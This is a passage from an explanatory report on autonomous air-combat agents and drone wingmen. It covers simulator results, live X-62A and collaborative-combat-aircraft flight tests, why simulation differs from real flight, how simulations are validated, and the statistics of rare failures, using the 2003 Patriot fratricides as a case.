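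Matches can mix aircraft types and range in size from one against one to at least ten against ten. Sun and Tan report that none of three earlier open environments (BVR Gym, Light Aircraft Game and B-ACE) lets researchers mix aircraft types. A one-against-one fight runs about 100 times faster than real time, so an agent can fly for several simulated days in an hour.

In their main test, Sun and Tan trained one agent only on the F-16 and another on five types of aircraft. Each agent then flew all five types against a single opponent that followed fixed rules. Each figure below is based on 960 matches. The middle column shows the first agent's results when it flew every aircraft with the flight controller set up for an F-16.

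| Aircraft flown | Trained on F-16, matching controller | Trained on F-16, F-16 controller | Trained on all five, matching controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 52.8% | 53.1% | 65.9% |
| F-15 | 47.4% | 24.9% | 52.9% |
| F/A-18 | 22.0% | 1.9% | 33.5% |
| F-22 | 80.1% | 0.0% | 77.1% |
| F-4N | 32.5% | 26.0% | 47.1% |
| Average wins | 47.0% | 21.2% | 55.3% |

In the F-22 results, an agent with the same policy won 80% of its matches with the right controller and none with the wrong one. A win rate therefore reflects the agent together with the aircraft and the controller beneath it, and a software change in one of the lower layers could make a good agent perform badly.

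The choice of opponent matters just as much. The learned agents clearly did better than a hand-written set of rules, which won only 20% of its matches in the same test. But they faced a single opponent whose rules never changed, and an agent can learn to exploit such an opponent without becoming good at air combat in general. Lockheed's agent trained against a far more varied group of opponents. Sun and Tan list self-play among the work still to do. They recovered only the totals from this experiment, not the records of individual matches.

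Sun and Tan also trained pairs of aircraft to fight other pairs, using two standard methods. Rewards rose over about 22.5 million steps with both methods, but they ran each method only once and do not claim that the aircraft learned to cooperate. Their simulator has incomplete models of jamming, communications, terrain, weather and countermeasures, and all its aircraft are crewed types. They suggest adding UCAVs.

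### Agents that explain themselves or follow a lead

Heron's agent surprised the pilots who watched it, and a human leading a drone wingman would need to anticipate such behaviour. According to Javorsek's slides, agents built from hand-written rules are easy to explain but seldom do anything new, while agents trained entirely by reinforcement learning can find new tactics but provide very little explanation of them. Systems that combine learning with rules or a hierarchy fall in between.

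Knowing which policy Lockheed's selector has chosen partly explains what its agent does. Pope and colleagues plotted the selector's choices over the course of a fight and found that it used the policies in different proportions against an opponent that moved at random than against a copy of itself. A pilot who saw that the aggressive policy was active might expect a close attack, but would still not know why the selector had chosen it.

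*Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI* (2025) applies explanation methods to a learned fighter agent. A demanding test of such methods would be to pause a fight, show pilots the explanation and ask them to predict what the agent will do next. If they predict no better than pilots who saw only the aircraft, the explanation has not helped them supervise the agent.

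Learned agents usually train with other software, so putting a person in charge of them requires another step. In *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, Selmonaj and Schneider (2025) train groups of fighter agents in a dedicated environment and then connect them to VR-Forces, a simulation program that many armed forces use. People can control some of the aircraft in real time while agents with different fighting styles control others. Selmonaj and Schneider see uses for the system in training and human-agent teaming.

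An agent that fights well against people may still be a poor wingman for them. If its reward covers only kills and survival, training gives it no incentive to stay where its lead expects it, hold fire while the lead identifies a target, or break off a winning attack when told to. Researchers would have to reward such behaviour or enforce it with constraints, then measure how well the team performs under a human lead.

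### Language models as advisers

Air-combat researchers have used language models, the software behind chatbots, mainly as advisers. Dantas (2026), in *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations*, presents MATE, which answers pilots' questions by searching tactical manuals for relevant passages and giving them to a language model, which writes the answer. The whole system runs on a local computer. This matters because, as *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) explains, military networks that are cut off from the internet cannot use cloud-hosted models, and sending sensitive data over public channels would be risky.

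Three Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots rated MATE's answers to five questions based on a publicly available manual. Dantas tried three small language models, and their average ratings ranged from 4.00 to 4.40 out of 5. If each pilot rated every answer once, each model received 15 ratings, and the best and worst models differed by only six points in total, which is too little to rank them. The pilots were satisfied with the speed, but the passages MATE retrieved were not always relevant enough, which was its main weakness.

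This test had no opponent and no aircraft to fly. A pilot who gets a poor answer from MATE can check the manual, but a pilot whose wingman makes a poor turn may have no time to correct it. Speed would also be a problem if a language model flew the aircraft itself. Lockheed's agent made 50 decisions a second, so a model that took two seconds to answer would miss 100. A language model could more easily replace the selector or plan the mission before take-off, but researchers would have to test it in those roles against capable opponents, as they do with other agents.

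## What happened when autonomy moved from simulators to aircraft?

When Heron's agent beat an F-16 pilot in 2020, both aircraft and their guns were simulated. In flight tests, engineers usually put the agent in a real aircraft first and keep the enemies and weapons simulated, which is cheaper and puts fewer people at risk. An announcement that an AI system "flew a combat mission" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which parts of the mission were real.

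### One airliner and three simulated bombers

In QinetiQ's 2007 trial, Squadron Leader Andy Blythe, a Royal Air Force test pilot, commanded four UCAVs from a Tornado fighter with a modified cockpit. A BAC One-Eleven, a small jet airliner, stood in for one of the UCAVs. The other three were simulated, as were the moving vehicles the group had to find. According to Flight International's *RAF fighter pilot controls four strike aircraft in trial*, Blythe ordered the group to search an area and attack together. QinetiQ's agents divided up the work and sent images to the Tornado by high-frequency radio. Blythe ranked the targets and authorised the attacks, which the group then carried out.

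Afterwards he said that managing the group was "no more difficult a demand than operating a sensor like a targeting pod". A targeting pod holds a camera and a laser, which the crew use to find a target and guide a weapon to it. Using one takes a good deal of attention, so the comparison suggests the job was manageable but not easy. This is one test pilot's opinion, and Flight International reports no workload measurements.

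The trial added a pilot in a moving jet and a radio link between aircraft in the air, both of which a simulator on the ground lacks. It could not test whether a real camera would give the pilot a clear enough picture of a real vehicle, because there were no real vehicles. An airliner also can't manoeuvre like a combat aircraft, so the agents never had to control a combat aircraft near its limits. The Ministry of Defence still planned to use the results to help decide how many crewed and uncrewed aircraft its future strike force should have.

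### Learned agents in the X-62A

Learned agents first controlled a real fighter in December 2022, when they flew the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counts 12 flights in the first half of that month, shared between its own programme and DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE). AFRL's agents fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range, while ACE's agents fought simulated opponents at close range. Although the opponents were simulated, the agents had to keep a real jet inside real airspace boundaries.

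EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory supplied agents for the ACE flights. Engineers could swap agents in minutes, and they could correct an agent using flight data and fly it again within hours. A safety pilot on board could take control at any time, so the team could fly an agent without first proving that it was safe on its own. The team had planned to use small-scale aircraft before a full-sized jet. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, said in DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that skipping this step saved a year or more.

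Hefron also said that the flights had brought no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". He did not describe the differences, so an outsider can't tell whether the agents turned a little wider than expected or chose different tactics.

ACE made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over that period. The flights were part of building the system, and the software used in September differed considerably from the software used in December.

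In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that the team began with defensive manoeuvres, went on to offensive ones and finished with the aircraft approaching nose to nose. They came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, which would put them just over a second from meeting if that was their closing speed.

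Heron's agent had passed within 100 feet of its opponents in the simulator. The Washington Times (2024) reports that the earlier simulator agent had not been trained to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. The ACE team trained and tested its agents on those rules, which covered the aircraft's flight limits, collisions with the ground or other aircraft, and clear lines of fire. The real flights were therefore a harder task than the 2020 contest, and the rules forbade at least one tactic that had won in the simulator.

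Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights. This is good evidence that the agents could fly close to another aircraft without doing anything alarming, but it doesn't cover the rest of the programme.

Officials did not say who won. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, had said in December 2023 that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test", after DARPA briefed him on fights between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. He did not say whether those fights took place in the air or in a simulator, so his remark doesn't show who won in September. He attributed the AI's advantage to reaction time, which he put at a few tenths of a second for the best pilot and a microsecond for the machine. A microsecond is far too low a figure for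 a whole decision. Lockheed's AlphaDogfight agent made a decision every 20,000 microseconds, and an aircraft needs much longer than that to change direction.

The X-62A tests still left out much of what makes combat difficult. Search, a test pilot of remotely piloted aircraft, wrote in 2025 that they had no real-world sensors, contested environments or non-cooperative adversaries, and included only air-to-air missions. A non-cooperative adversary has not agreed to limits on the fight beforehand. The F-16 pilot in the ACE dogfights was a real opponent, but had rehearsed the safety rules and wanted everyone to land safely.

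### Real sensors in 2026

Some of these gaps have since narrowed. Army Recognition reported that Lockheed Martin announced in February 2026 that an agent trained in simulation had flown missile-evasion manoeuvres in the X-62A. The aircraft carries people, so the missiles were presumably simulated.

In a test series called HAVE HEAT, which ended in April 2026, the agent used live data from an infrared pod on the X-62A to intercept a crewed T-38 jet. The pod detects the heat of other aircraft. In the earlier dogfights, people had locked onto the target and the agent had only flown the aircraft. In HAVE HEAT the agent locked on by itself, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*.

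Lockheed counted 27 completed intercepts in eight flights. The magazine's account doesn't give the number of attempts, so the success rate is unknown. Intercepting an aircraft is also easier than fighting it, especially if its pilot doesn't try to escape. Even so, the agent in HAVE HEAT completed its intercepts without the perfect information that the AlphaDogfight agents had.

The Air Force is now fitting the X-62A with a radar and more computing power. It expects to finish the installation by the end of 2026 and to resume more elaborate tests in early 2027.

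### Wingmen under a pilot's command

The X-62A flights tested how well an agent could fly and fight. Other tests have examined whether a person can direct such aircraft from somewhere else. The table lists five of these tests, all in the United States.

| Test | In the air | Simulated, or on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin, 2024 | A battle manager in an L-39 jet; two L-29 jets under AI control | Two enemy jets; the L-29s' sensors and weapons |
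| US Navy, December 2025 | Two BQM-177A drones | The F/A-18 that led them; two enemy aircraft |
| F-35 and MQ-20 | One MQ-20 drone | The F-35, with its pilot in the cockpit on the ground |
| F-22 and MQ-20, February 2026 | One F-22 and one MQ-20 | The threats |
| F-22 and YFQ-44A, October 2026 | One F-22 and one YFQ-44A | The combat tasks |

In the Lockheed test, the battle manager picked targets on a touchscreen, and the two L-29s worked together to defeat the mock enemies. The War Zone's *Skunk Works Tests See AI-Enabled L-29 Jets Fly Mock Air-To-Air Mission* calls it the third test in its series and the first in which a person supervised the AI in real time. The battle manager rode in the L-39 but did not fly it, so the test is a poor guide to the workload of a fighter pilot who must supervise the AI while flying.

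The Navy's BQM-177A is a target drone, built to fly like an enemy missile or aircraft so crews can practise shooting at it. Shield AI, a US software company, put its Hivemind agent into two of them. Commands sent from a virtual F/A-18 assigned them patrol areas to defend, and they responded when simulated enemies tried to enter. According to Southern Maryland News Net, Navy official Veronica Wesson called it the first time her organisation had flown a fully autonomous aircraft on a mission beyond the sight of its remote-control operator. Target drones cost much less than operational aircraft, so the Navy can make mistakes with them early. Flying them reveals faults in the software and radio links, but they handle differently from the collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) the Navy eventually wants.

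General Atomics has long used its MQ-20 Avenger, a jet drone, as a stand-in for future combat aircraft. An F-22 pilot first controlled one with a tablet in October 2025, over a test range in Nevada. AviationPros' *An MQ-20 Drone Just Teamed Up with an F-22* (2026) describes a February 2026 flight in which the pilot ordered the MQ-20 to move its waypoints, fly combat patrols and take on mock threats. The F-35 version of the test lasted three and a half hours and included a radio link that worked beyond the line of sight. It tested the link and the software thoroughly, but the pilot was on the ground, so it did not test controlling the drone while flying another aircraft.

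Michael Atwood, a General Atomics vice president, flew in a jet with a tablet and found it "really hard to fly the airplane", let alone operate its weapons and think about a drone as well. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* reports that the February flight replaced the tablet with software on the F-22 and an interface called Bashi. But Airforce Technology's account of the F-35 test describes Bashi as a tablet, so the cockpit may have changed less than SlashGear suggests. Neither outlet reports any measurement of the pilot's workload.

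### The first flights with real CCAs

By September 2026, both of the Air Force's CCA types, Anduril's YFQ-44A and General Atomics' YFQ-42A, had flown in formation with crewed fighters. *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (Newdick, 2026) and *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026) both describe real teaming as still to come.

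In October, an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A broad orders in flight, and the drone's software worked out how to carry them out. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the drone manoeuvred and performed simulated combat tasks in real time. This is delegation in Miller's sense, between two real aircraft.

According to Airforce Technology, the Air Force did not disclose which manoeuvres the drone flew, what the simulated tasks were or whose software it used. Shield AI later said the software was Hivemind. Without the other details, it is hard to say how much the pilot delegated. A directive could be "patrol this area and deal with anything that enters", which would leave much to the agent, or "turn to heading 090", which would leave little.

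The pilot also commanded only one CCA, half the number in the Air Force's plans. According to ExecutiveGov, the Air Force awarded production contracts for both CCA types in June 2026, four months before the F-22 flight. It wants 500 combat-ready CCAs by 2032. Testing and production now overlap, so some faults found in flight will have to be fixed in aircraft already built. This is less of a problem for software, which engineers can replace, than for hardware.

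On 26 October several CCAs flew in formation under Hivemind and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range, a first for the programme according to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026). Shield AI did not say how many aircraft took part or what type they were, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*. The company expects that the Air Force will eventually be able to fly a mission, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. This would speed up fixes, but a pilot who had learned to predict a drone wingman's behaviour might find it slightly changed after an update.

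Weapons tests have followed a similar path. In July 2026, a YFQ-44A conducted a live-fire test against a simulated target. Around the end of November, a YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, from its internal weapons bay over the Mojave Desert. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the missile's target was digital. Firing a real missile at a digital target tests whether the aircraft can release the weapon safely, which a simulation can only estimate, but not whether the missile would have hit a real target.

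Some tests cover abilities other than fighting. A flight of the XQ-67A, another US experimental drone, combined the real aircraft with live, virtual and constructive simulation. AFRL used it to see whether the drone could process and pass on combat data over long-range links (Airforce Technology, *AFRL, ACC fly XQ-67A drone to test autonomous teaming*). Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat has also flown with a US F-15EX fighter during Valiant Shield, a US-led exercise in the Pacific (D'Urso, 2026, *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield*).

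All these events involved a handful of aircraft. In December 2026 the Air Force sent two CCAs of each type to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed fighters. According to UA.News' *US Air Force drones head to first large-scale exercise in Florida*, Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, whose unit is trying out the CCAs, had said in September that they had never done such an exercise "for real". A large exercise adds crowded airspace and busy radio channels, which a small test can avoid.

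### Why flight differs from simulation

An agent that flies well in a simulator will fly a real aircraft equally well only if the two aircraft respond alike and the agent receives the same kind of information from both. Even moving an agent from one simulator to another can go wrong. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) stresses the need to match the format of agents' observations and available actions. For example, if one program records a bearing to the left as 270 degrees and the other as −90, an agent trained on the first may misread the second.

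**Flight-model error.** A simulator calculates an aircraft's motion from a model of its aerodynamics, engine and controls. The survey notes that designers have to balance the model's sophistication against its speed, because an agent may need millions of practice steps. Even a modest error can matter. The radius of a level turn is

radius = speed² / (g × √(n² − 1))

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and n is the load in G. At 200 metres per second, an aircraft that can hold 6 G turns with a radius of about 690 metres. If the real aircraft can hold only 5 G, the radius is about 830 metres. An agent flying straight at an airspace boundary, and used to turning away at the last safe moment, would cross it by 140 metres. It would see itself turning too wide, but by then it would already be turning as hard as it could.

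Engineers can use flight data to correct the model, as AFRL did after the X-62A flights. They can also vary the aircraft's characteristics during training, as Sun and Tan did, so that the agent doesn't depend on one exact set. With the X-62A, they can also program the real aircraft to handle more like the simulated one. That is convenient for testing tactics, but an agent that flies well in the X-62A may still struggle in a production CCA, because engineers can't change how that aircraft handles to match the simulation.

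**Sensor noise.** An infrared sensor measures direction with some error and does not directly measure distance. At 20 kilometres, an error of a tenth of a degree puts the opponent 35 metres to one side of its true position. If the next reading, a second later, is wrong by the same amount in the other direction, an aircraft flying straight will seem to have moved 70 metres sideways. An agent trained only on perfect data may turn in response to a manoeuvre the opponent did not make.

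Averaging several readings reduces such errors, but the average lags behind the opponent's actual position, so engineers have to balance noise against delay.

**Delay.** Sensors, computers, radios and control surfaces all take time to respond. If these delays add up to 0.2 seconds, two aircraft closing at 1,200 miles per hour come about 350 feet closer before a command takes effect. An agent that decides 50 times a second makes ten decisions before it sees the effect of the first. If it was trained in a simulator that responded instantly, it might keep adding to its first command and then have to reverse when all the commands took effect, swinging the nose back and forth across the target. Training with realistic delays teaches the agent to wait, provided the engineers know how long the delays are.

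Radio links in a simulator work unless someone programs them to fail, but in real flight, hills, distance, the aircraft's own wings and enemy jamming can all interrupt them. If two CCAs divide targets between them by radio and a message is lost, both may attack the same target even though each followed its rules. A CCA that loses contact with its pilot may also keep following an order the pilot has since cancelled.

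When a conventional uncrewed aircraft loses its link, it follows a fixed list of actions, such as climbing and flying to an agreed point. These actions may not suit the situation, but everyone else knows where the aircraft will go. An agent that worked out its own response might choose a better route but be much harder to avoid. DonanımHaber's *ABD, yeni nesil havacılık paradigmasını test etti*, an article on a Turkish technology site, lists jamming and lost links among the things the Air Force still had to test after the October flight.

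**Traffic and safety rules.** The US Federal Aviation Administration restricts flights with nobody aboard, which is one reason so many tests use jets that can carry a pilot. Safety rules also affect the agent's behaviour. An agent may learn in a simulator to escape an opponent by diving close to the ground, but in flight, separate safety software pulls the aircraft up at a minimum height. This leaves the aircraft climbing, slow and in front of its opponent, a position the agent was trained to avoid and may never have encountered in the simulator. To prepare the agent for this, engineers have to include the safety software in the simulator.

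### Correct but unexpected

Even if engineers have dealt with every one of these causes and the agent flies exactly as it did in training, its supervisor may still not understand what it is doing. A test pilot who worked on the CCA programme discusses this problem in a 2026 essay for War on the Rocks, a US defence commentary site. In autumn 2025 the pilot's job was to take over from an agent if necessary, and the essay compares the work to handling a dog.

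Aircrew learn to treat unexpected behavior as a fault, because an autopilot follows fixed rules and turns the wrong way only if something has broken. An agent, however, can turn in an unexpected direction because it has found a correct solution that its supervisors had not considered. In the essay's example, an aircraft is patrolling a rectangular area when one corner becomes unavailable. A human pilot would adjust the route slightly to follow the new boundary, but the agent might cut across the corner to cover more ground. An operator who mistook this for a fault would override a good patrol.

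That example is imaginary. In the one real incident in the essay, the surprise was a bad one. On the first live flight of the shared autonomy software in one of these aircraft, the agent had to hold a height and speed inside a marked area and decide for itself which way to turn. It made what the pilot calls an inappropriate turn. The pilot stepped in and sent it to a heading chosen before the flight, to reduce the risk of a mid-air collision. The incident supports the essay's claim that some easy tasks are difficult for agents, but not its claim that surprises are often good. Testing the second claim would require recording every surprise over many flights and working out what would have happened without an override.

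The pilot wants the Air Force to write a manual for supervising agents on any aircraft. It would classify tasks by how hard they are for the agent rather than for a person, and express the risk as a probability. Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of operating manuals for CCAs, but according to the pilot, no guidance yet teaches operators to judge whether an agent that behaves unexpectedly "is smart or broken".

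A probability would help, but an operator also needs to know how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose 19 out of 20 surprising turns are sound and the other would cause a collision. On a quiet patrol, an operator should override all 20, because the 19 good turns save only a little fuel. With the same odds but a missile chasing the aircraft, the operator should probably leave the agent alone, because overriding a good turn could also lose the aircraft.

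The operator also needs time to decide. On the test flight, the pilot's job was to watch the agent, and the team kept a specialist on call. A fighter pilot who can only glance at each wingman now and then will miss most of the unexpected turns and often see only where the aircraft has ended up. The agent may eventually control the aircraft from engine start to landing, except for choosing targets and using weapons. The pilot would then discover many of the agent's unexpected actions when it asks for permission to fire.

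## What can a simulation prove about a real military system?

A pilot who has met a CCA's agent only in a simulator must judge how closely its behaviour in the air will match, and an air force must make the same judgement before it buys the aircraft. How much a simulation helps depends on the claim. It can provide strong evidence that pilots make fewer mistakes with one display than with another, but it is a poor guide to how many they will make in a war.

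### Four questions about one experiment

In Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, a robot contradicted people's judgement of a target at random. The experiments are convincing in some respects and weak in others.

The robot's disagreement almost certainly caused people to change their answers. The robot disagreed at random, so the cases where it disagreed should have been no harder than the rest, and people kept about 98% of their answers when it agreed. Researchers call this kind of support for a causal claim internal validity. The Rafale study has less of it, because practice could explain some of the improvement.

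A changed answer only partly measured overtrust, the concept in the study's title, because someone who has lost confidence in their own memory can sensibly change an answer without trusting the robot much. A purpose-built questionnaire doesn't necessarily solve this problem of construct validity. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes one written for US soldiers who use armed drones and armed four-legged robots. The answers fell into four groups. One concerned whether the machine worked and followed the plan, one how dangerous it was, and one how it compared with a soldier, while the fourth made little sense. The researchers concluded that their questionnaire might not clearly measure trust, perhaps partly because some questions were confusing.

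People remembering a symbol on a photograph do not closely resemble pilots identifying a vehicle on live video, so the study has little external validity for air combat, as Holbrook and colleagues themselves warn.

The result is very unlikely to be due to chance. In the laboratory, 135 people changed 58% of their answers when the robot disagreed. Even if each person counted as a single observation, the margin of error would be only about eight percentage points.

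Lyons's study of pilots with four CCAs has nearly the opposite strengths to Holbrook's. Its participants were experienced fighter pilots in a cockpit simulator, but there were only 13 of them. A larger sample would fix that, but it would not make Holbrook's task more like a pilot's.

### Approval for a stated use

Armed forces use three steps to decide whether they can rely on a simulation. In verification, engineers check that the program does what its designers specified. In validation, they check that it matches the real world closely enough for a particular purpose. In accreditation, an official accepts the simulation for that purpose.

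In the earlier example, an aircraft turns with a radius of 690 metres in the simulator but needs 830 in the air. If the program calculates the turn correctly from its specification, it passes verification, but its validity depends on its use. The error hardly matters in a study of which display helps pilots notice that a drone has left its search area. But an error of 140 metres could decide the result of a test of whether the agent can stay inside an airspace boundary. An official could reasonably accredit the simulation for the first use but not the second.

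*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually clear example of validation. The team trained a neural network to point a small satellite's sensor in a chosen direction while keeping the sensor at least 45 degrees from the Sun. They tested the network first with textbook physics, then on the same type of processor the satellite uses, then with the satellite's control electronics, and finally in orbit.

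After the flight, the team reran the ground simulations from the satellite's actual starting conditions. The satellite's simulated orientation was usually within five degrees of the real one. The largest differences came while the satellite was settling after a big turn, so the simulations are less reliable for those moments. Hobbs and colleagues say exact predictions before the flight were nearly impossible because nobody could know the starting conditions precisely enough. The earlier tests were useful mainly for showing trends and the range of likely performance.

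A combat simulation is harder to validate than a simulation of an aircraft's flight, because its outcome also depends on a pilot and an enemy. Engineers can measure an aircraft's turning circle, but they cannot test how an enemy would respond to collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) in a real war.

The Patriot, a US Army air defence missile system, illustrates how a design that suits one use can fail in another. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017) reports in *Patriot Wars* that one of the contractor's engineers told him the company had adapted the logic for this mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space.

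Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and targets are easier to misidentify. Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, found in early studies that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use it. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when the mode seemed to work well against Iraqi ballistic missiles, although this didn't show that the system could tell a missile from a friendly aircraft.

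### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose an agent completes *n* independent test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence:

upper limit ≈ 3/n

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
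| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

An agent that completes 300 simulated runs without a failure could still fail as often as once in every 100. Lockheed's AlphaDogfight agent, for example, stayed above the 1,000-foot limit in all 300 test matches. That is a good record, but it is compatible with as many as 100 descents below the limit in 10,000 fights.

Showing that a failure rate is very low requires more test fights than anyone could fly. To show that an agent fails less than once in 100,000 fights, engineers need 300,000 fights without a failure. At five minutes each, these would take 25,000 hours in the air. *BVR Sim*, which runs one-against-one fights about 100 times faster than real time, could finish them in about ten days.

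The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes tests of the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The system pulled the aircraft up 1,670 times in 103 flights without a failure. Counting each pull-up separately gives an upper limit of 0.18% on the failure rate. But pull-ups on the same flight share an aircraft, a pilot and the day's weather. If a fault tends to affect a whole flight, counting the 103 flights makes more sense and gives a limit of 2.9%.

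More runs also do nothing to correct a model that leaves out a cause of failure:

real failure rate = rate from causes in the model + rate from causes left out

Suppose an agent completes a million simulated missions without attacking a friendly aircraft. Its failure rate from causes in the model is then at most about three in a million. But suppose the simulator leaves out a kind of radar interference that occurs on one real mission in 500 and makes the agent attack a friendly aircraft. The real failure rate is then about 2,000 in a million. Ten million simulated missions without a failure would lower the estimate to at most 0.3 in a million and make the engineers more confident, but the real rate would still be about 2,000 in a million.

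### What a simulated war leaves out

Experiments usually keep participants busy, because an uneventful hour produces no data. Rebensky's participants met a soldier about every 12 seconds. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, about 60 Patriot units were on duty for 30 days and engaged nine enemy missiles. At that rate, each unit would engage one missile every 200 days on average. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A 15-minute simulated mission can reproduce the panic, but it can't show how the long period of boredom beforehand affects the operator's response.

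Trust also develops over much longer periods than an experiment usually covers, so a participant who spends one morning with a simulated wingman is still forming a first impression. Wang (2025) and six co-authors reviewed more than 200 hours of flight tests from 2021 to 2023 to trace how people gained, kept or lost trust in an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot.

Fear and fatigue are harder to simulate. Researchers can keep participants awake, but they cannot make them believe they are about to die. The lack of real consequences also does not bias the results in one predictable direction. Pilots who might kill a busload of people may check a target more carefully than participants do, but pilots who think a missile is about to hit them may approve an attack sooner. Researchers therefore cannot correct a simulated error rate by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

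A participant in a simulation also answers only to a researcher and doesn't face the pressure for results that a pilot gets from commanders. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the culture among Patriot units emphasised "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". An experiment on automation bias that leaves out such pressure may underestimate how readily crews accept a recommendation.

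Enemies and civilians respond to what an air force does. If a pilot needs ten seconds to examine each possible missile site, the enemy has a reason to build cheap decoys and show many at once. Civilians may flee along the road that the agent has learned to associate with military convoys. Simulated enemies and civilians that follow fixed rules don't adapt in these ways, and even those that learn can only take the actions their simulator allows.

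*Make Automation G.R.E.A.T (Again)*, which concerns French fighter pilots, recommends studies with real operators, real tools and real consequences. This is good advice, but no one can responsibly arrange the consequences of killing the wrong person. Realistic exercises can supply some of the other conditions. Mezzacappa and colleagues collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, from a table-top war game to live firing. At the live firing, all three drones broke and the armed robot malfunctioned, so only four of the six soldiers assigned to the robot could finish a round of practice. A simulation includes such failures only if someone programs them in. The team had already added the difficulties and errors seen in earlier exercises to its virtual environment, which made it a better model of the machines soldiers really use.

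### What can carry over anyway

Defenders of simulation can accept all these omissions and reply that most experiments compare two designs or look for faults rather than try to predict a number.

Road-safety researchers, who can compare a driving simulator with a real road, distinguish between absolute and relative validity. A simulator has absolute validity if people drive at the same speed in it as on the road. It has relative validity if a change, such as a narrower lane, slows people down in both settings, even by different amounts. Similarly, a simulator that gets pilots' error rates wrong might still show correctly which of two displays causes fewer errors. Pilots using either display are unafraid and rely on the same imperfect simulated radar, so these flaws may largely cancel out in the comparison.

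A simulator's errors cancel out in a comparison of two designs only if they affect both similarly. The AlphaDogfight simulator left out debris, which favored agents that attacked at very close range. With debris, a more cautious agent might have won. In Sun and Tan's results, the F-22 had the highest win rate of five aircraft types when it used its own flight controller and the lowest when it used the F-16's, so a simulator with the wrong controller would have ranked the best aircraft last.

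Research on simulator fidelity suggests that overall realism matters less than the features that affect the decision under study. Studies of flight training found that pilots can learn cockpit procedures well on a cheap mock-up if the controls and instruments are in the right places. The same mock-up would be useless for learning to land in a crosswind. In the satellite tests, the textbook physics model predicted pointing almost as well as the tests with real electronics. The meta-analysis of eye-tracking studies found that the link between gaze and performance depended strongly on whether the task preserved the mental work of the real job. For a study of how well pilots catch an agent's mistakes, that probably means spending money on believable evidence and a second task that competes for attention before a moving cockpit.

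Faults found in simulation carry over to the real system more reliably than success rates do. Before the satellite flew, its team ran thousands of tests with textbook physics but only ten with the flight processor. Those ten revealed an error in how the software calculated its pointing commands and showed that it was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between them. Both problems were in the software that would fly, so the team did not need a perfect model of space to know they were real. Similarly, the QinetiQ agents would drop a target after an uncertain operator rejected it. That fault came from the system's own rules and would have been just as harmful over a battlefield.

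A single failure can disprove a claim that a system never fails in a particular way, but successful tests can't establish that claim, however many there are. A simulated failure may, however, come from the simulator. If a simulated drone crashes because the digital terrain has a hole in it, the crash doesn't show a fault in the real drone. Engineers have to trace each failure to its cause and check whether the real system has the same problem.

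### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot missile defence system provides a check on these arguments because both its tests and its use in war have been publicly described. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Patriot stopped eight of the nine missiles that threatened defended areas, and probably the ninth. But it also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. It had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

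This failure rate depends on the denominator. Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, two of them against friendly aircraft, which is 18%. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board points out that Patriot units had millions of possible chances to observe friendly aircraft. If there were two million, one fatal error per million observations would account for both shootdowns. Demonstrating a lower rate would have taken about three million trials without a fatal error.

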